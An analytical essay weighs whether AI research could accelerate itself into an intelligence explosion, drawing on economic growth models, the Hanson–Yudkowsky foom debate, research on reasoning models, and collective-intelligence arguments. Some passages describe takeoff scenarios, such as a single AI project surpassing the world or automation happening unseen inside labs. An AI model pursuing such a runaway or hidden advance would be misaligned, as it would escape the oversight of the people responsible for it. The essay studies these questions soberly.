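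None of these figures shows how much faster AI itself is improving. An engineer can add eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress, especially if AI makes long programs easy to write. OpenAI's figure measures what the company puts into research rather than the results. A hundredfold rise is also hard to interpret without the starting point, since the share could have gone from 0.1% to 10% or from 0.01% to 1%. The surveys rely on people's impressions of their own work, and METR's gives a much smaller gain than Anthropic's.

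Claude's research decisions are more relevant to whether AI research could accelerate itself, because choosing what to try next is one of the hardest parts of research for AI to take over. But a system that beats people 64% of the time on the decisions Anthropic tested may still not be able to run a research programme. Recent models also outperform people who had 8 to 40 hours to solve the same optimization problems, but they often fail at complicated debugging.

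This unevenness could cut an acceleration short. AI is likely to help most where it is easy to check whether a change has worked. Suppose that training a model takes two processes, each using half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process ends up needing no compute, training becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" like this, in which progress speeds up, then stalls until AI can help with whatever is limiting it. They also think AI's progress could accelerate at tasks such as programming and mathematics long before it does at work where success is harder to measure.

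Forecasters have disagreed about how much AI research will accelerate itself. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth of effective compute, which combines chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Clark was predicting a different outcome and had seen nine more months of progress.

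### Better AI and cheaper AI

Jones's equation implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one, which Tadepalli finds implausible. Under the equation, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. It would be just as wrong to assume that enough copies of a weak AI system could do anything a strong one can.

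He therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research AI can do with a given amount of compute on the tasks it has already taken over. A software-driven intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and extra progress in one cannot make up for too little in the other.

If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but the research still has to wait for humans to finish theirs. If only capability improves, AI can take on more kinds of work, but all of it has to share the same chips, so each task gets less computing time.

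Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of progress, and both have to be above 1. He estimates that AI has been getting about 2.5 times more efficient each year, while the number of staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4 times a year. This gives an efficiency return of 1.07, which means that when total research doubles, AI becomes about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep the process going.

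For capability, he starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only humans could do before, and he attributes just under half of the trend to better software and the rest to more compute. The resulting capability return is 3.45, which looks high, but he bases it on how long people took to finish 96 of METR's tasks. Ord notes that those tasks take people at most 16 hours, while a research project can last for months. If the longest tasks make up more of AI research than of METR's collection, AI will take over the remaining work more slowly than he estimates.

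To test how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. He warns that this figure reflects only the range of published estimates he used, so it is not the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency would be the bottleneck, because it had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

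Humans always keep some tasks in this model, but they can still stop mattering much to research output. If efficiency is the bottleneck, long-run output depends on the amount of compute, and hiring more people makes almost no difference. If capability is the bottleneck, output depends on the number of people doing the remaining human tasks, so a laboratory with twice the staff gets about twice as much done. Tadepalli's central estimates point to efficiency as the bottleneck, which would make human labour matter little even without full automation, but those estimates are too rough to rely on.

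His model does not cover AI systems with better research judgment than any human, except as an efficiency gain on tasks AI already does. It also leaves out the compute laboratories use for experiments, which may be the biggest obstacle.

### Whether experiments would hold AI back

AI researchers, whether human or artificial, usually have to test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of compute. If a laboratory gets a million artificial researchers but can still run only a hundred large experiments a month, most of the new researchers may have nothing useful to do. But they might design such good experiments, or learn so much from small ones, that a hundred large ones are enough.

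Whitfill and Wu show that if labour can replace compute easily enough, an explosion is possible as long as extra AI researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find. If labour can't, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve. But if ideas did become easier to find, human researchers could set off an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

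They tried to measure this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If the companies responded by using much more compute per employee, this would suggest that compute and employees can replace each other.

In Whitfill and Wu's simplest model, compute can easily replace researchers. When wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee, and anything above 1% counts as easy replacement. But experiments now need more compute, because the models researchers study have become larger. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many near-full-size experiments a company could run, instead of its raw compute, the figure fell to −0.10. A negative number makes no sense in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from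 zero, and zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

The two results support opposite conclusions about an explosion, and the data are too weak to decide between them. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. The companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on the final training of models. An error in the assumed ratio would not affect the results if it was the same every year, but one that changed over time could invalidate them, particularly the estimate based on large experiments.

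There is separate evidence that better algorithms depend on more compute. Tadepalli describes a study by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of AI model with and without later inventions. They accounted for an almost 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of it came from changes that help equally at every scale. The rest came from changes whose benefits depend on how much compute a model uses. If that continues, a laboratory with brilliant AI researchers but no new chips could find many better algorithms and gain little from them.

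A bottleneck in experiments or training would be a bigger problem for the research-first view than the difficulty of automating research. Replacing human researchers with AI would still leave the process dependent on society, and would make chip suppliers more important.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad is much more sceptical. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but denies there is good reason to expect it to improve itself until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. He thinks claims about such extreme growth need extraordinary evidence. A famous model from 1960 extended the trend in world population and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. Population growth had been speeding up, but the acceleration didn't last.

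One of his main arguments is that good ideas get harder to find, whoever is looking for them. Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars of research in the United States led to over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one by the 2000s. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies put far more people and money into the research.

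The growth models allow for ideas getting harder to find, which β measures, so the question is how quickly they get harder. The chip example is less discouraging than it sounds. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over that period, so an eighteenfold rise in research effort means only about 14% more effort for each doubling. In Solomonoff's loop, every doubling of computing speed would also double the research that the AI systems could do, which is far more than 14%. But chip research also needs factories and equipment, which AI labour would not automatically supply.

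Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck is enough to stop an explosion. If nine-tenths of a process can run faster but the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. He also expects physical limits to constrain growth, including the supply of energy and the size of atoms. These are good reasons to doubt that growth would continue through many orders of magnitude, but Ord considers a tenfold speed-up dangerous.

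Another objection is that huge increases in computing power have produced only modest increases in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks.

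This argument is weaker than it looks, at least for the games. As Ord explains, chess ratings are logarithms of a player's odds of winning, so when a rating rises steadily, the odds grow exponentially. The gains look slow or fast depending on the scale. Cunningham and colleagues' three-number test avoids this problem, because changing how they measure capability raises one of the numbers and lowers another by the same factor. Thorstad is still right that anyone who talks about a thousandfold increase in intelligence should say what that means.

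Thorstad's most convincing criticisms are of the philosophical arguments for an explosion. Chalmers held that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supported this by comparing Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who designed nothing similar. Thorstad replies that the comparison covers only one moment, very early in the history of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It also conflates intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but unable to do what he did. The newer calculations, including the optimistic ones, raise the same worry about generalizing from one moment, because they all assume that a few years of data are informative about a much longer process.

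Defenders of the singularity hypothesis have replied that they can rely on a weaker version, which makes less extreme claims about growth, has better arguments behind it and would be almost as worrying for safety. This seems to be a good reply to Thorstad, but it gives less support to the research-first view. If AI speeds up research but cannot sustain the acceleration by itself, progress will still depend on a growing supply of chips and people from outside the loop, and whoever provides them will affect when, and perhaps whether, a singularity happens.

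## How money and chips feed the research

Income from AI may pay for some of the chips and people that the research loop cannot supply. A more capable system earns its developer more from customers and attracts more investment. The developer spends the money on chips and data to train an even more capable system. This economic loop doesn't require AI to do any research, so it could work at a company with only human researchers, provided that customers pay more for better AI and that extra chips make AI better.

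If this loop is strong, the people who buy and fund AI help accelerate its progress, and anyone who holds the research-first view has to explain why buyers and funders are only a background condition.

### What the money buys

A developer can use chips to train models, run experiments, or run AI systems that do research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems, the chips now available to one leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The leading companies currently employ thousands. A company could therefore buy chips to serve its customers and later use them to run AI researchers, although this would leave fewer chips for the customers.

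Money also buys data. Developers have relied heavily on text from the internet and demonstrations by experts. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can get around this by generating their own attempts and learning from whether they work. Biology may require real experiments, which take longer and cost more.

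Better software can be used almost immediately, but better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. The economic loop is therefore slower than the research loop, which is one reason Cunningham and colleagues left the economic loop out of their estimate of how strong the feedback in AI research is now.

Even a slow feedback loop between research and the economy can matter. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors produced a singularity, in the mathematical sense, within six years. Full automation of software research is a large assumption, so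 the simulation is better evidence of how much the other sectors would add than of when a singularity would happen.

The income in such models can be a country's whole output or a single company's revenue. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is self-evidently already running within companies, since a developer that grows can afford more chips. There is much less evidence of the loop in the wider economy. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. An AI company can keep growing for a while in a slow-growing economy because it needs only a small share of the rest of the economy's money.

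### How fast money and chips are growing

Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how quickly the main inputs to AI have been growing, most of them from Epoch AI.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of AI companies | About 3 times | 8 months |
| Computing capacity of the world's AI chips | About 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Compute used to train notable models | 4 to 5 times since 2010 | 5 to 6 months |
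| Staff at leading laboratories | 2 to 3 times | 8 to 12 months |

Some companies differ a lot from these averages, notably Anthropic in its revenue. The training compute figure is the least certain, because there is little data on models released after 2024. Revenue doesn't have to grow as fast as compute, because the same money buys more compute each year.

According to Chan and colleagues, the leading AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Those were government projects with fixed goals, and the government could stop paying once it had built an atomic bomb or landed people on the Moon. AI companies, by contrast, have to keep persuading customers and investors to pay.

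Growth at this pace can't continue for long unless the economy grows much faster too. If AI spending started at 1% of a country's output and tripled every year while the economy barely grew, it would reach 27% after three years and 81% after four. Cunningham and colleagues call this running out of GDP and count it among the best arguments against a lasting acceleration. The company-sized loop therefore eventually needs the economy-sized loop, for which there is hardly any evidence yet.

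### Adding the loops together

The research loop and the economic loop strengthen each other because both pass through the same AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition under which the two loops together can sustain an acceleration.

Write ε(X, Z) for the percentage by which X rises when Z rises by 1%. As before, A is the efficiency of algorithms, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find. C is capability and Y is income. The remaining letters are what the income buys: T is compute for training, D is data, E is compute for experiments, and K is compute for running AI researchers. Progress accelerates by itself if three channels add up to more than 1:

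- Research channel: ε(dA/dt, C) × ε(C, A) / β
- Training channel: ε(Y, C) × [ε(C, T) + ε(C, D)]
- Experiment channel: ε(Y, C) × ε(C, A) × [ε(dA/dt, E) + ε(dA/dt, K)] / β

The research channel is the research loop from the previous section, in which better AI finds better algorithms. In the training channel, better AI brings in more income, which pays for more compute and data to train the next system, with no need for new algorithms. In the experiment channel, the extra income pays for experiments and AI researchers to improve the algorithms.

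Because the channels add, AI progress can accelerate even if no single channel exceeds 1. A research channel of 0.6 could not sustain an acceleration alone, but it could if money contributed another 0.5. If better AI brought in no extra income, ε(Y, C) would be zero, the training and experiment channels would disappear, and any acceleration would depend on the research loop.

The condition assumes that when income rises by 1%, the compute and data the developer adds each year also rise by 1%. In practice, a company might pay the extra income to its shareholders instead, or demand from other buyers might raise the price of chips.

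What AI gets better at also matters. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to improve first at tasks where success is easy to check. If so, the research loop might speed up while the economic loop gains little, because most customers would see little reason to pay more.

### A worked example

Nobody has yet measured all the quantities in this condition. The calculation below uses figures from Cunningham and colleagues to show how the channels could combine, but the calculation itself is not theirs.

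Their rough estimates put the research channel at about 0.59. For the training channel, suppose revenue triples every year and capability rises by 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is roughly the recent pace of Anthropic's models. Each point then brings in about 7% more revenue, since the natural logarithm of 3 (about 1.10) divided by 15 is 0.073.

The index rises by about 6.5 points when the logarithm of training compute rises by 1. Multiplying 0.073 by 6.5 gives a training channel of about 0.48. Adding the research channel brings the total to about 1.06, just over the threshold.

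Small changes in the assumptions would put it well above or below.

| Assumption | Research | Training | Experiment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.59 | 0.48 | Left out | 1.06 |
| Better AI explains only half of revenue growth | 0.59 | 0.24 | Left out | 0.82 |
| Claude makes engineers 2 times as productive, not 4 | 0.29 | 0.48 | Left out | 0.76 |
| Two-thirds of research spending goes on compute | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.38 |

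(The totals use unrounded figures.)

The example attributes all revenue growth to better AI, but some must have come from customers learning to use the systems, lower prices and larger sales teams. With the research channel at 0.59, better AI would have to multiply revenue by about 2.6 a year to bring the total to 1, so these other causes could account for only a little of the growth.

The example has no delays, although a data centre can take years to build. Delays don't change whether the total exceeds 1, but they lengthen each trip around the loop, which by Ord's theorem can matter more than how much each system improves on the last. The example also leaves out data and the experiment channel, except in the last row. That row is based on an estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models.

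For these reasons, 1.06 is only an illustration. Cunningham and colleagues list estimating the full condition as future work. The example does show that AI progress as a whole could sustain itself even if the research loop alone is too weak to do so. At these figures, the training channel couldn't sustain progress alone either, because better AI would have to multiply revenue by about ten every year to bring that channel above 1.

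### What investors expect

The example uses revenue because it is fairly easy to observe, but Cunningham and colleagues remark that AI laboratories pay for their work mainly with outside investment, so their budgets depend largely on what investors expect.

This makes the loop less dependable than the equation suggests. A laboratory that earns 10 from customers and raises 30 from investors can spend 40. If its revenue triples but the investors leave, it can spend only 30, so it has to cut its budget by a quarter even though the research has gone well and the customers are pleased. Investors' expectations can also help the research, by funding the chips for a system years before sales could have paid for them.

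Cunningham and colleagues note that capability has risen steadily with the logarithm of training compute across many orders of magnitude. Investors can therefore roughly estimate how much better the next model will be, though not how much customers will pay for it. Their estimate is still a belief about the future, and investing on that basis helps make it true.

Moore's law is the best-known example of a technological forecast that helped make itself true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip company Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for ten years. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years, though nothing in physics required either pace. A chipmaker that expected its rivals to double their components in two years had to plan to do the same, and its equipment suppliers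 had to have the machines ready by then. From the 1990s until 2016, the industry published roadmaps that set out what each kind of supplier had to deliver, and when, for the trend to continue. Moore came to regard his law as something of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

A shared forecast can coordinate companies that would each lose money by moving alone, since a new machine for making chips is useless without the materials and designs to go with it. It can also keep them spending as the work gets harder. By Thorstad's figures, chip research effort had to rise eighteenfold to keep the doublings coming. A forecast cannot make an impossible chip work, and engineers made all of the improvements, but their beliefs about each other's plans help explain why so many of them were working on the same problem at the same time.

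AI has no official roadmap of this kind. But if investors and chip suppliers all expect the next generation of models to need several times as much compute, they may build enough for it, and researchers will then look for ways to use it.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky about whether this kind of growth would happen across a whole economy or inside a single project. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts from that debate. "Foom" is slang for an extremely fast rise in an AI system's abilities.

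Hanson and Yudkowsky had begun to disagree ten years earlier. In an email discussion of Vinge's singularity by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hanson wrote that AI progress seemed to depend on "lots of little insights" that take years of reading and experience to accumulate, in contrast to Yudkowsky's idea of a few big wins. Another participant, John Clark, asked what would happen if a billion small insights were necessary but the rate of discovering them rose astronomically. Hanson replied that he would need to hear why it should rise so much. He also argued that people have always had many more ideas than they could put into practice, so the speed at which society can absorb change has long limited growth.

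Clark's question is a good one, because an AI workforce could in principle supply many small insights. But it would not remove the limit on absorbing them, which affects the economic loop more than the research loop. A laboratory can adopt a better algorithm in days, while its customers may take years to reorganize their work around it.

In 2008 Hanson presented his doubts as a business plan for an imaginary company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that can each improve the others, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade a venture capitalist that UberTool had even a tiny chance. He thought that sets of tools do sometimes improve each other very quickly, but that these bursts usually run out. By his count, no more than three had made a large and lasting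 difference to the growth of the world economy.

Hanson's test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team should use computers to build better tools for building tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood the power of computers long before most people did, and he had a skilled team. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that an effective tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tool.

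Yudkowsky thought Engelbart was the wrong comparison. In comments on Hanson's posts, he pointed to recursivity, his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for its own further work. He thought that this, and the way earlier wins make later ones easier, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Engelbart's tools helped people work but did not improve their brains.

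Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) compares this to investing in bonds. Someone who invests the same amount every year gets steady growth, while someone who reinvests the returns gets compound growth. An AI system that rewrites its own methods of thinking would similarly reinvest its gains, except that the improvements would pass through a chain of effects. Yudkowsky argued that such a process should either stall quickly or go "foom", his term for explosive improvement. It would stay at a pace humans could follow only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

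Steady compound growth can have any rate, as one reader pointed out in arguing that there is no keyhole, but it is still a special case. If each doubling makes the next one even slightly faster, growth will eventually run away, and if it makes the next one slower, growth will fade. The keyhole between these outcomes can be wide in practice, though. If every doubling raises the growth rate by 3.5%, the growth rate takes 20 doublings to double, so a loop with a strength just above 1 could look like ordinary steady progress for a long time.

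Hanson listed factors that determine how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. The lead tends to be large if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to be small if firms need each other's products, since the winner's suppliers gain as well, or if information leaks and rivals can copy what works. Yudkowsky accepted the list after Hanson changed a sentence about its purpose, and he added several more factors. They disagreed about how strong each factor would be. Hanson didn't see why AI systems should benefit more from earlier wins than teams of humans with good tools would.

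In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Hanson later described the scenario he doubted, in which a small team with one AI system starts with resources that are "tiny on a global scale". It finds a big innovation in software architecture, which helps it to find several related ones. Soon it is better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world combined, which also has AI. The blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the alternative Hanson had in mind as more like the Industrial Revolution, in which people invent things over decades and each invention helps others to make the next, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways.

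### What has happened since 2023

Hanson looks right about the resources. The leading projects are large and well funded, and their combined capital exceeds, relative to GDP, what the United States spent on its most famous technical projects. They depend on outside companies for chips, so those suppliers share in their success, as Hanson expected of firms that need each other's products. Chan and colleagues also report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all use AI extensively in their own research, so the method doesn't give any one of them an UberTool.

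There is also some support for his claim about thousands of small insights. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that many people had already worked on. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress almost stopped after spending a few thousand dollars. The returns to spending on human labour declined much more slowly. But the comparison covered only one problem, and the agents' results came from one run.

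Yudkowsky was right that AI would become much more involved in its own improvement than Engelbart's tools were. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Within about six months of 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. These are the company's own figures. They show that AI very quickly became a resource for its own makers, but they don't measure how much faster AI improved as a result.

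Yudkowsky can also point to how general the systems are. A few model families have improved at mathematics, science and programming together, rather than each field developing its own tools. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems in 2023 could complete only AI research tasks that take a human expert seconds, while today's best systems can complete some that take hours or days. Companies also use new systems internally before releasing them, so a good deal of automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. That is closer to UberTool's plan than to a market in which everyone can inspect and copy the latest product.

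Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky has been proved right on the most important question, which is what happens once AI can do nearly all of the research. Chan and colleagues describe recent progress as rapid but largely steady. Hanson would expect that, but it is also compatible with Yudkowsky's argument, which was about a feedback loop that no longer relies on people, as today's still does. Opinion has moved a little towards Hanson on speed. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* says that few people now think an overnight foom is plausible, because experiments and training runs take time. It says an explosion over months is still possible, which would be far faster than the Industrial Revolution.

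### Whether money only sets the speed

A defender of the research-first view might accept all of this and reply that money only determines how soon researchers succeed. On this view, the algorithms for superhuman intelligence can be found no matter who pays for the search, and investors pay only because the research has gone well. Engelbart's story fits this reply better than Hanson's use of it suggests, because the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing spread even though his funding ran out and his team broke up.

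But if the research loop's strength is about 0.59, money affects whether progress keeps accelerating, as well as how fast it goes. With a fixed supply of chips and people, each improvement leads to a smaller one and the acceleration fades. It continues if each gain in capability brings in enough new income. The same research could therefore lead to an intelligence explosion in one economy and slowing progress in another. The slower economy might still eventually reach superhuman AI, but without the runaway process that the research-first view attributes to research.

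Money may also affect which algorithms researchers find. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic efficiency. If both start at 10, capability is 100. Raising algorithmic efficiency alone to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, because there isn't enough compute to use it. Raising both to 100 gives 10,000. Real AI is unlikely to be this rigid, but Gundlach and colleagues also found evidence that the biggest gains depend on scale.

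Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the investment itself may cause this. Researchers who expect more chips next year have a reason to look for methods that work on large numbers of chips. They have little reason to look for methods that need more compute than anyone can afford, and couldn't test them anyway. If compute stayed scarce for a long time, researchers might instead learn to make much better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

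This helps the defender somewhat, because it means research might find a way around a shortage of money. But that route would be different, and would probably lead to a different kind of machine. If a method needs the largest data centres in the world, the few companies that can pay for them will control the resulting intelligence. Far more people could use a method that works on a small training run, including some whom no investor would have funded.

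## Whether societies, not single minds, become more intelligent

Some anthropologists, philosophers and AI researchers hold that human intelligence has always belonged mostly to groups, so an intelligence explosion would be a change in how minds work together. They think both loops misdescribe intelligence by starting with an AI system that becomes more capable while people and companies supply it with chips, money and ideas. If they are right, the research-first view is mistaken about what a singularity is, as well as about what causes it.

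### From primate groups to AI agents

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) claim that each earlier jump in intelligence came from a new kind of group that thought together, not from better individual brains. They reject the idea of one giant mind that improves itself.

Evans and colleagues start their history with primates, whose intelligence rose with the size of their social groups rather than the difficulty of their habitats. Language then allowed people to build on what earlier generations knew, which the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the cultural ratchet. Writing, law and bureaucracy moved some thinking into institutions that outlast their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the whole economy, so they consider the system functionally more intelligent than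 the scribe.

Evans and colleagues see AI as the next step. Developers train language models on what people have written, so the models absorb the results of a great deal of human communication. AI agents can also copy themselves, give each copy a subtask and combine the results. They expect eight billion people to work with hundreds of billions of agents in groups that keep changing. In their view, more powerful AI would come from organizing these groups well, so they want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents, such as digital versions of courts and markets, as into the agents themselves.

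The argument is explicitly conditional on AI developing the way intelligence did before, and a few past cases can't show that it must. The primate case also fits badly. According to the social brain hypothesis, life in large groups favoured animals whose brains could keep track of all the others. Group life may have been the cause, but the result was a better individual brain. Writing is a stronger example, because people's brains were presumably about the same before and after it. But writing took thousands of years to spread, so even if the next jump is social, it may not be an explosion.

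### Voices inside one model

Evans and colleagues also rely on an experimental study that two of them co-wrote, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). Reasoning models are language models that write out long chains of steps before they answer. The researchers gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects to two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models built on the same base models.

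Another AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checked the written steps for signs of conversation. For problems of the same kind and reasoning of the same length, DeepSeek-R1's steps were about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to include questions followed by answers. They were also 21 points more likely to shift perspective and 19 points more likely to reconcile conflicting views. In one chemistry problem, Gemini counted five distinct voices, including a sceptical one that kept rechecking the assumptions.

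To test whether this style helps, Kim and colleagues looked inside a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found a component that becomes active on words like "Oh!" in conversation and strengthened it while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and fell to 23.8% when they suppressed the component instead.

They also trained a small model on these puzzles and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and its reasoning came to include more questions and contradictions of earlier steps, even though the reward did not depend on them. Models first trained on example dialogues improved faster than models first trained on monologues with the same correct answers. After 40 training steps, the dialogue version of one model scored about 38% and the monologue version 28%. For another model,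 the scores after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. A version of the first model trained on neither kind of example eventually caught up with the dialogue version.

These experiments are good evidence that something about this style of reasoning helps, but weaker evidence that the helpful part is social. Strengthening a random conversational component raised accuracy by only about four points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one, so most of the gain came from one component that the researchers had picked. An "Oh!" may simply prompt the model to check its work, which the altered model did much more often. A statistical analysis traced only about a fifth of the gain to checking and three similar habits, but the rest could come from anything those measures missed, whether social or not.

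The voices raise a similar problem, because one mind can produce several of them. Kim and colleagues tested the judge on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed, and its estimates of the number of speakers closely tracked the true numbers. But those debates had several speakers, and the judge would presumably also find several voices in a convincing quarrel written by one novelist. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether a model's reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining a discussion.

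Evans and colleagues are less cautious, writing that the conversational structure causally accounts for the models' advantage on hard reasoning tasks. But the experiments that tested causation used small models and mostly simple arithmetic. They also stress that nobody trained the models to argue with themselves. The models weren't rewarded for arguing, but they had first learned from human writing, which is full of arguments, so the later training may have strengthened a pattern they had already learned.

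### Knowledge that no one person could work out

The argument that human intelligence is collective predates these models. In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet used it against Good's argument in his essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. Chollet argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in the tools, books and institutions of civilization. No human has designed a mind better than their own, so he saw little reason to expect one AI to do it alone. He thought civilization as a whole improves itself, but at a roughly steady pace, because each advance makes the next one harder.

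The philosopher Levy (2016), in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, gives examples of what individuals can't do. In 1846, sea ice trapped two British ships at King William Island in the Arctic. Everyone on the well-equipped expedition died, although the local Netsilik Inuit considered the island rich in resources. About fifty years later, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen survived two winters there because the Netsilik taught him how. Levy concludes that nobody is clever enough to invent everything needed to live in such a place. The Inuit could live there because each generation had improved slightly on what the last one knew.

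If Levy is right, an AI that was merely cleverer than any person might be in the same position as the British explorers. But he also says nothing prevents AI systems from acquiring culture, and language models have learned from far more writing than anyone could read in a lifetime. His argument, like Chollet's, works best against an AI that has to discover everything for itself, which is not how companies build AI today.

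Some knowledge never gets written down, though. Levy describes explorers in Australia who ate cakes made from nardoo seeds. They had watched Aboriginal people grind the seeds but missed the earlier step of roasting them. The cakes filled them up while depriving them of vitamin B, which probably hastened their deaths. A model trained on the explorers' notes would have made the same mistake.

### What happened in Tasmania

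How much a group knows may also depend on its size. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) presents a mathematical model of this effect to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tool. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more. The Tasmanians' ancestors had made bone tools at least 18,000 years ago, but these became rarer and disappeared about 3,500 years ago.

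In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better because of luck or experiment, and the next learners copy the best of those. In each round, the group's average skill changes by:

Δz = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

When people learn a skill by copying, a larger group is more likely to include someone who surpasses the original. Skill grows only if N, the number of people who learn from each other, is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577), where α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original and β is how much the copies vary. Otherwise, skill declines.

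Suppose α is eight times β for barbed spears, which are hard to copy, and five times β for plain ones. A group then needs about 1,670 learners to keep improving its barbed spears but only 83 to keep improving its plain ones. If the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 800, which is Henrich's rough figure for Tasmania, people keep improving their plain spears while their barbed spears get worse. They lose the barbed spears without any individual becoming less intelligent.

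Henrich was writing only about people, but the same formula can be applied to AI. Computers can copy files perfectly, so agents need not lose skills through copying, and α could be zero. The pace of improvement would then be β × (0.577 + ln N). Doubling the variety of the agents' attempts would double the pace, but going from 1,000 agents to 2,000 would increase it by only 9%. A hundred agents would improve faster than a million whose attempts varied a third as much. This suggests that a company with very many copies of one model could still gain a lot from anyone who thinks differently.

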